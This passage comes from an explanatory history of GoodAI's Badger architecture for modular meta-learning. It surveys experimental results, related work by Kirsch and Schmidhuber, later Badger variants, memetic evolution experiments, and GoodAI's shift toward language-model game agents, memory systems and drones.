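Training for variety helped on three tasks, but all the results were well below those on the leaderboard. On the walking task, Guttenberg found that searching ten times as much brought no improvement, and that codes of three numbers worked about as well as codes of 64. Retraining the network from a different random start made more difference. Some networks had average scores of around −40, while others never averaged above −100. Guttenberg concluded that the codes were probably large enough, but that each network had random gaps in the behaviour it could produce.

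This is a problem for Badger because an agent that learns only in its activations can learn only what its fixed weights can express. Guttenberg suggested spreading each task over several modules, so that small networks could cover simpler behaviours and combine them. The experiment supports trying this, but it used a single network, so it does not show that modules would solve the problem.

Andersson had more success with the additional memory table. A single recurrent network, shown images of handwritten digits seven pixels at a time, reached 90% accuracy after 20 passes through the data and then stopped improving. With the table, it reached 94% after 20 passes and 96% after 50. In the guessing game with several experts, the table made learning more reliable and reduced the number of training episodes needed. This suggests that remembering was part of the difficulty. But the table used a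 lot of graphics memory, and many of its rows held nearly the same information.

Vítků's robot-arm experiments provide the clearest evidence for transfer to different sizes. Experts with a shared policy learned to control the original five-segment arm less well than a single network did. Vítků also trained experts on branching arms with eight segments and ran them on arms with 30. The experts performed reasonably well if they exchanged messages only with their neighbours, and when he moved one target, the different parts of the arm responded largely independently.

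Vítků also found that training was less reliable when experts used the same weights in every round of messages, which Badger's design requires. The experts did not have to learn a new task during their lifetime, and the simulator let Vítků train them directly by gradient descent. The results therefore support modular control but do not test whether communication can serve as a learning algorithm.

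Researchers outside GoodAI produced better evidence for that. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*, replaced each weight of a neural network with a tiny recurrent network. These tiny networks shared the same weights but kept separate states, and they sent messages forwards and backwards. The system had about 2,400 shared weights and 257,200 numbers in its states, or roughly 107 for each weight. After training on handwritten digits, its learning algorithm could also learn from other datasets, such as pictures of clothing, and it often learned faster than gradient descent.

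Kirsch and Schmidhuber's result supports GoodAI's argument that a small shared policy with a large memory should generalise. But they helped their system considerably by arranging the units like an ordinary neural network and giving each output its own error signal, whereas the guessing game provides one number for all outputs together. A Badger agent also has to work out which expert caused an error and, eventually, which experts should communicate.

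### When modular agents should do better

At its workshops in May and June 2020, GoodAI asked what an agent gains from having many experts. The clearest advantage was in handling variable numbers of inputs and outputs, which the robot arm experiments later confirmed. The participants also expected an advantage when each expert has information that the others need. In one example from GoodAI's summary of the May workshop, if any one expert's input is missing, the others can only guess the answer.

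The researchers wanted the experts to deliberate and refine their answer, not simply average their opinions. Their model was a 1970 experiment by Jay Hall and W. H. Watson in which groups worked on a NASA survival exercise. They also thought that a group of experts could consider several possible futures in parallel.

According to GoodAI's report on the June workshop, a single network should do better than a group of experts when a task has a fixed size and no natural way to divide it, because nobody then has to choose the size of each expert or the connections between them. The participants also suspected that shared weights create strong local optima, which fits what Šimánek had found. In May they had acknowledged that results did not yet necessarily support the benefits they hoped for, and that having many experts was "interesting, not necessarily good", although very likely necessary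 to go beyond existing systems.

Badger was difficult to compare with ordinary networks because the two were so different. The participants suggested expressing Badger as an existing deep learning architecture to make the comparison fair.

### Moving learning into the inner loop

The most worrying observation from the May workshop was that agents improved with more outer-loop training but not with a longer inner loop. An agent that has acquired a general way of learning should benefit from more time on a task. These agents seemed to do most of their learning in the outer loop, and then to stop improving in the inner loop at a level the outer loop had set.

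The participants proposed two main ways to change this. One was to keep some information, such as sensory data, away from the outer loop, similar to the "hollow brain". The other was to train small networks on so many kinds of task that only a general strategy would fit in their weights. They suggested combining tasks that involve handwritten characters, small photographs and simulated robots. This proposal follows from GoodAI's original argument about capacity, which the guessing game was too simple to test.

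But a longer inner loop makes the outer loop harder to train. The participants wanted lifetimes of millions of steps, and doubted that gradient descent could work over that many. They reasoned that if an agent chose ten modules out of a thousand, training would need to send corrections back through only those ten. They also considered building long procedures by repeating short ones, as a programmer does with a loop.

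Even then, a strategy that works for 20 steps may fail after 2,000. An approximation with tiny errors within the range it was trained on can have enormous errors outside it. The participants thought this might depend on the kind of strategy the agent learns. In the guessing game, for example, it could calculate the answer from a few measurements or keep making small corrections, as gradient descent does. They wanted to find guarantees that an agent would keep converging when it ran for longer than in training.

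They also asked how an agent could benefit from extra time without new information. One answer was that thinking can make information the agent already has usable, as when someone decodes a message. They proposed an experiment in which agents set themselves problems, write small programs to solve them and exchange the useful ones. If this worked, the agents should get better at an outside task without practising it, and improve further with more time or more agents.

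## Later versions and GoodAI's move to other work

By June 2021, GoodAI was trying two ways of getting Badger agents to keep learning throughout their lifetime, which it called Automatic Badger and Manual Badger in its research roadmap. Automatic Badger kept the original plan of using an outer loop to find one or a few expert policies by meta-learning. In Manual Badger, programmers write most of the rules, leave out the outer loop, and let the system run indefinitely to see what develops.

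An early example of Manual Badger was an evolution simulation that Rosa described in January 2021. Clear species evolved when the simulated world had continents and isolated islands with narrow passages between them. On a uniform grid, the population stayed much the same everywhere. Getting identical units to become different was an old problem for Badger, and in this simulation geography gave them a reason to do so.

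Manual Badger also dropped the shared policy. It starts with one policy per expert, and these policies may become more alike over time. This avoids the long chains of updates that made training hard, but the design can no longer rely on the argument that a small shared policy has no space to store the solutions to individual tasks.

In both branches, GoodAI wanted agents to reuse old skills when learning new ones, and it distinguished two kinds of reuse. Some skills are parts of others. Detecting edges, for example, is part of recognising objects, which fails without it. Other skills, such as reading, are tools for learning, and someone who forgot how to read would still know what they had learned from books. GoodAI wanted its test tasks to cover both kinds.

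### Versions with a learned policy

Attention Badger continued the 2019 prototype in which experts find each other through queries and keys. Input experts produced only keys and values, output experts produced only queries, and the experts between them produced all three. The agent could handle inputs of different sizes, and GoodAI thought it might also be possible to add experts, but ten times as many experts need about a hundred times as many comparisons. The method was also very sensitive to how sharply attention focused and how long the keys and queries were. The right settings depended on the task, which is a problem for an agent that should adapt to new tasks without an engineer's help.

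In Cellular Automata Badger, experts sit on a two-dimensional grid and exchange messages only with their neighbours, so the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of experts. However, messages take many steps to cross a large grid. If each expert has four neighbours, a message needs 198 steps to travel from corner to corner of a 100 by 100 grid, and training has to send corrections back through all of them. GoodAI reported progress in adding experts, in learned communication, and in getting experts to develop a common language for translating between alphabets, but gave no figures. The experts' starting states encode the policy they should follow, and GoodAI hoped to find one set of weights that could carry out any policy encoded this way, much as a computer runs different programs. But if training supplies those states, some of the knowledge about the task still comes from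 the outer loop.

Koopman Badger is a learned optimiser, a network that computes the changes to another network's weights. GoodAI treated the optimisation as a dynamical system, in which each state determines the next. The Koopman operator, a mathematical tool from 1931, describes such a system as a linear one with infinitely many dimensions. In a linear system, every step multiplies each independent component by a fixed number, its eigenvalue. A component dies away if the eigenvalue's size is below 1 and keeps growing if it is above 1, like the corrections in a long inner loop. The optimiser can therefore use estimates of the eigenvalues to detect whether the process is settling down or diverging.

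GoodAI reported that this optimiser worked over much longer runs than earlier learned optimisers and generalised significantly better to new tasks, although the roadmap contains no measurements. Such optimisers still receive gradients from a conventional program, so Koopman Badger kept a human-designed method in the inner loop, where GoodAI had originally wanted learning to emerge from messages. GoodAI continued this work, and three of its researchers presented *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers* at the machine learning conference ICML in 2022.

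Plasticity Badger changed the connections in a network using learned rules partly inspired by biology. In early 2021, GoodAI replicated Keren Gu and colleagues' study of rules that learn when only some of the data has labels. It then wanted to know how many separate rules a network needs, and how to make the rules work on tasks outside their training set. The roadmap reports no other results for this version.

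Beyond-Backprop Badger was the most ambitious version. Backpropagation is the standard procedure for tracing an error back to the weights that caused it. GoodAI wanted training to discover together how the network produces an answer, how it traces an error, and how it changes in response. In June 2021, researchers were still looking for the properties that make such a system work and building a minimal agent. Their planned work included making convergence more reliable and finding out why the learned models fitted their data poorly.

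### Variable Shared Meta Learning

GoodAI's researchers took inspiration for Beyond-Backprop Badger from Variable Shared Meta Learning, which Louis Kirsch and Jürgen Schmidhuber developed outside GoodAI. Their system replaces the weights of an ordinary network with tiny recurrent networks. Kirsch and Schmidhuber cited Badger as related work and said their own contribution was to show that sharing weights produces more general learning algorithms.

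In the simplest version, there is one unit for every pair of an input *a* and an output *b*. Each unit updates its state by the same rule:

s(a,b) ← f( s(a,b), F(a), B(b); θ )

Here F(a) is the forward message from the input, B(b) is the backward message from the output, and θ is the set of shared weights. When the system processes an image, F(a) starts as the brightness of one pixel. After the system makes a prediction, B(b) carries the error for one possible answer. This update is very close to the one a Badger expert performs, except that the units have a fixed arrangement.

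Kirsch and Schmidhuber first tested whether such units could imitate backpropagation by training the shared weights to reproduce its calculations. The units then learned to recognise handwritten digits without gradient descent, reaching 90% accuracy with one layer and 87% with two. On pictures of clothing, accuracy was 80% with one layer and 76% with two. Ordinary gradient descent was still more accurate, perhaps because small errors in the imitation accumulated.

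They then stopped specifying how the units should learn, and instead used an evolutionary search for shared weights that made as few errors as possible over 500 digits, shown one at a time, with the units starting from random states. The resulting algorithm could handle image sizes and numbers of classes that it had not met in training. After training on image datasets, it could also learn to tell whether the sum of a list of numbers was positive, a task unlike image recognition. A single recurrent network trained in the same way adapted badly to unfamiliar datasets. GoodAI did not make this comparison in its guessing game, and the result favours many small units with shared weights.

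To see how the algorithm learned, Kirsch and Schmidhuber showed it two examples of each digit, one after the other. When it got the first example wrong, it almost always got the second right with high confidence. Gradient descent failed to learn in the same 20 steps. The algorithm seems to associate a new input with its label almost immediately, instead of making many small corrections.

The algorithm had several limits. It stopped improving too early on new tasks, much as Badger agents had stopped benefiting from a longer inner loop. Running a small network in place of each weight also takes a lot of computation, which grows with the square of the network's state size. Kirsch and Schmidhuber used 16 numbers per state, which multiplies the computation by 256. Training was more likely to get stuck when more steps separated an input from its feedback, although early experiments suggested that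 a wider variety of tasks could help.

### Grants for outside researchers

GoodAI also paid other researchers to work on Badger's open questions. GoodAI (2020) announced a $300,000 fund on 10 August 2020 at a workshop on meta-learning and multi-agent learning. In 2021, VentureBeat reported that nine projects had received over $650,000, all of it from Rosa, and the total eventually reached $900,000.

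Some of the research questions that GoodAI offered to applicants concerned the main gaps in the evidence for Badger itself. They included how to prove that an agent adapts through its inner loop rather than relying on what the outer loop has already learned, when a group of agents has an inherent advantage over a single one, and how to show that a learned way of learning has not simply fitted its training tasks.

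Some of the grants led to published papers, often on related subjects. Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo had proposed a mathematical theory of why modular learning might help an agent scale, generalise and pursue several goals. Their paper, *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, addresses the more basic question about agency of when a system can be regarded as solving a problem that it only partly observes. Kai Arulkumaran's project on generating video game content led to a paper with Roberto Gallotta and Lisa Soros. A grant also produced an open-source spaceship generator for Space Engineers. None of these results tests whether identical experts can learn through messages.

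### Memes

In the second half of 2021, GoodAI concentrated on Memetic Badger, a form of Manual Badger. A meme, in Richard Dawkins's sense, is an idea or habit that spreads because people copy it. GoodAI's *Memetic Experiments for an Open-Ended Learning Paradigm* (2021) also drew on dual inheritance theory, the idea that people inherit both genes and culture. Rosa was impressed by how fast science had advanced in recent millennia without any apparent change in the human genome. Perhaps the information passing between experts, like culture, can improve while their policy, like the genome, stays the same.

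In *Bootstrapping of memetic from genetic evolution via inter-agent selection pressures*, Guttenberg and Rosa (2021) tested whether memetic evolution could start by itself. They built a population of attention-based neural networks that could choose which messages to exchange. Genetic evolution changed the networks' weights according to how well each network did its task. The memes were patterns in the messages that one network copied from another.

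Evolution requires copying, variation and selection. Guttenberg and Rosa found that selection by the networks themselves was essential. When the networks could influence which messages spread, the population came to copy memes accurately while new memes kept appearing. Without that influence, little favours a message that survives copying over one that gets garbled.

However, the memes had almost no connection with the tasks, and neither helped nor harmed the networks' ability to learn them. A meme can spread just by being good at getting copied. This was a serious result for Badger, where learning was supposed to happen through messages, because it showed that units could develop rich communication that contributed nothing to the task.

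At the beginning of 2022, Rosa (2022) wrote in *Review of 2021 & Plans for 2022* that Memetic Badger still needed more work, especially on connecting the evolution inside the agent with the challenges of its environment.

The next experiments, described in GoodAI's *Research Diaries* (2023), took place in FlatWorld, a two-dimensional simulation in which thousands of units searched for food and tried to survive. Each unit carried between five and ten memes, which were now tiny neural networks of about 1,000 weights each. The memes voted on what the unit should do and whether it should join a group. When two units came close, a meme could pass from one to the other. If a unit died, all its memes failed with it, so selection favoured memes that worked well together.

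This was very different from the frozen policy of 2019, because the memes were sets of weights and units learned partly by exchanging them.

The simulation could run 100,000 units at more than 30 steps per second. Large groups formed, moved in a coordinated way and used energy more efficiently than single units. GoodAI found this encouraging but published no measurements of how much of the improvement came from the exchange of memes. Surviving in FlatWorld is also a single fixed challenge, so the experiment could not show that the units learned new tasks faster.

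### From Badger to language models

In late 2019, at about the same time as Badger, GoodAI started preliminary work on the project that eventually replaced it, a video game with intelligent characters later called AI People. The game was at first a side project. In April 2022, GoodAI was still publicly committed to collective learning and helped Google Research and a university in Prague organise *From Cells to Societies*, a workshop on the subject at the machine learning conference ICLR.

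By October 2022, large language models, networks trained to predict text, controlled the game's characters. In *The Future of AI in Games*, Rosa (2022) explained the method to game developers. The program writes a description of a character's personality, surroundings and past conversations, and the language model predicts what the character will think, say or do next. The program then converts the prediction into an action the game allows. This did not always work. In one demonstration, the player asked a character for a gold ingot, and she twice threw honey at him instead.

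Rosa considered lack of memory the biggest limitation of language models, since they kept nothing from one request to the next and did not improve with experience. He also saw the game as a gradual path to general AI, because a game character needs many of the same abilities as any general agent.

In the spring of 2023, GoodAI still planned to work on Memetic Badger. Its February post on FlatWorld hoped for "more impactful results in the coming months". In *Review of 2022 & Plans for 2023*, published in April, Rosa (2023) planned to continue the work and look for groups that grow ever more complex. At the beginning of 2022, he had spent most of his time on Space Engineers, followed by the AI game and then Memetic Badger. By the time of the review, the AI game came first and Memetic Badger was still third.

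Rosa (2024) gave the clearest account of the change in *My review of 2023 & Plans and predictions for 2024*, published that January. He wrote that in 2023 GoodAI had turned to practical applications and agents built on language models, while "moving slightly away" from scientific research and from other architectures, including Memetic Badger. He explained that he had long doubted deep learning because he thought its models could not generalise or keep learning. Work on the game in 2021 and 2022 convinced him that a language model could do an agent's reasoning and that engineers could add what it lacked.

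Rosa also pointed out that language models already worked and that many researchers and companies were improving them. He put GoodAI's own architectures at level 2 or 3 on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a proven system. Continuing with them might have taken another 20 years. Rosa was judging where to spend effort, and he did not say that any experiment had refuted Badger. He firmly denied that GoodAI had given up on general AI.

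GoodAI still pursued lifelong learning after the change, but with a different method. In 2024, it released a benchmark for long-term memory, which tests whether an agent can use information from much earlier in a conversation. It also released Charlie Mnemonic, a personal assistant that combined OpenAI's GPT-4 with GoodAI's own memory system. Rosa gave the example of an assistant that learns to write emails differently to Anna than to John. GoodAI's engineers designed this memory system, whereas Badger's experts were supposed to learn what to store and which other experts to send it to.

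In November 2025, GoodAI presented Prometheus, a project to build swarms of drones that fly indoors without a pilot, GPS or a radio signal. In April 2026, GoodAI reported a test in which a drone flew into a building through a window, passed through smoke and narrow corridors, and came out again. An operator gave the drone only general directions, with a few mouse clicks.

GoodAI does not appear to have announced an end to Badger. In 2026, its website still called Badger "the unifying framework for our research", but the latest Badger work shown there was the FlatWorld simulation, and the recent posts on the same page were about drones. The evidence suggests that GoodAI gradually withdrew from Badger during 2023, after about two years in which Rosa had focused increasingly on language models.

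### Learning with frozen weights in language models

Language models have since popularized one of Badger's central ideas, that a network can learn without changing its weights. Given a few worked examples, a language model can often apply the same pattern to a new case. Researchers call this in-context learning.

In his 2022 talk, Rosa said that language models do not learn from experience, then described a case in which GPT-3 made use of a user's correction. The user had asked for a word similar to "good", and GPT-3 gave a word that was similar in the wrong way. The user corrected it, and a separate program saved the correction. When a similar question came up later, the program added the correction to GPT-3's input, and GPT-3 answered properly without being retrained.

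Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, cites induction heads as an example of modules that emerge in language models without being designed. An induction head is a part of the attention mechanism that finds an earlier passage resembling the current one and copies what came next. This simple way of learning from the input developed because it helped to predict text.

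The resemblance to Badger goes further than frozen weights. A Transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, keeps separate activations for each position, and passes information between positions through attention. A longer text therefore gives it more memory without more weights, much as extra experts would in Badger. But there are also important differences:

| | Badger as GoodAI planned it | In-context learning in a typical language model |
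|---|---|---|
| Goal of training | Adapting quickly to new tasks | Mainly predicting text |
| Structure | Many experts that run one policy repeatedly | One network whose layers usually have different weights |
| Communication | In any direction the topology allows | From earlier positions in the text to later ones |
| Where new learning is kept | In the experts' internal states | In the text and the activations computed from it |
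| How long it lasts | The agent's whole lifetime | As long as the text remains in the input |

GoodAI had thought the outer loop would need to reward fast adaptation directly, but language models acquired a broad ability to adapt mainly by predicting enormous amounts of varied text. This fits GoodAI's expectation that varied training would produce more general learning, though the variety came from human writing rather than from a minimum viable environment.

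Many researchers who favour modules want them to be specialists. Salatiello defines a typical modular system as one whose parts perform different functions and exchange information only when needed. In language models that use a "mixture of experts", each expert has its own weights, whereas Badger's experts all share the same weights. Earlier, in *The Role of Bio-Inspired Modularity in General Learning* (2021), StClair, Hahn and Barenholtz found Badger's results on generalisation promising but objected that its experts had no internal modules, which they believed an agent needs to learn new things without forgetting old ones.

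GoodAI's own game came closer to the original idea of Badger. In another of Rosa's demonstrations, a player asked a merchant for a sunflower. The merchant had none, so he asked another character for a seed, and a farmer planted it, fetched water from the well and brought back the flower. The characters had different personalities and memories, and they cooperated by sending each other messages. But they used a language the model had learned from people, whereas Badger's experts would have had to invent their own.
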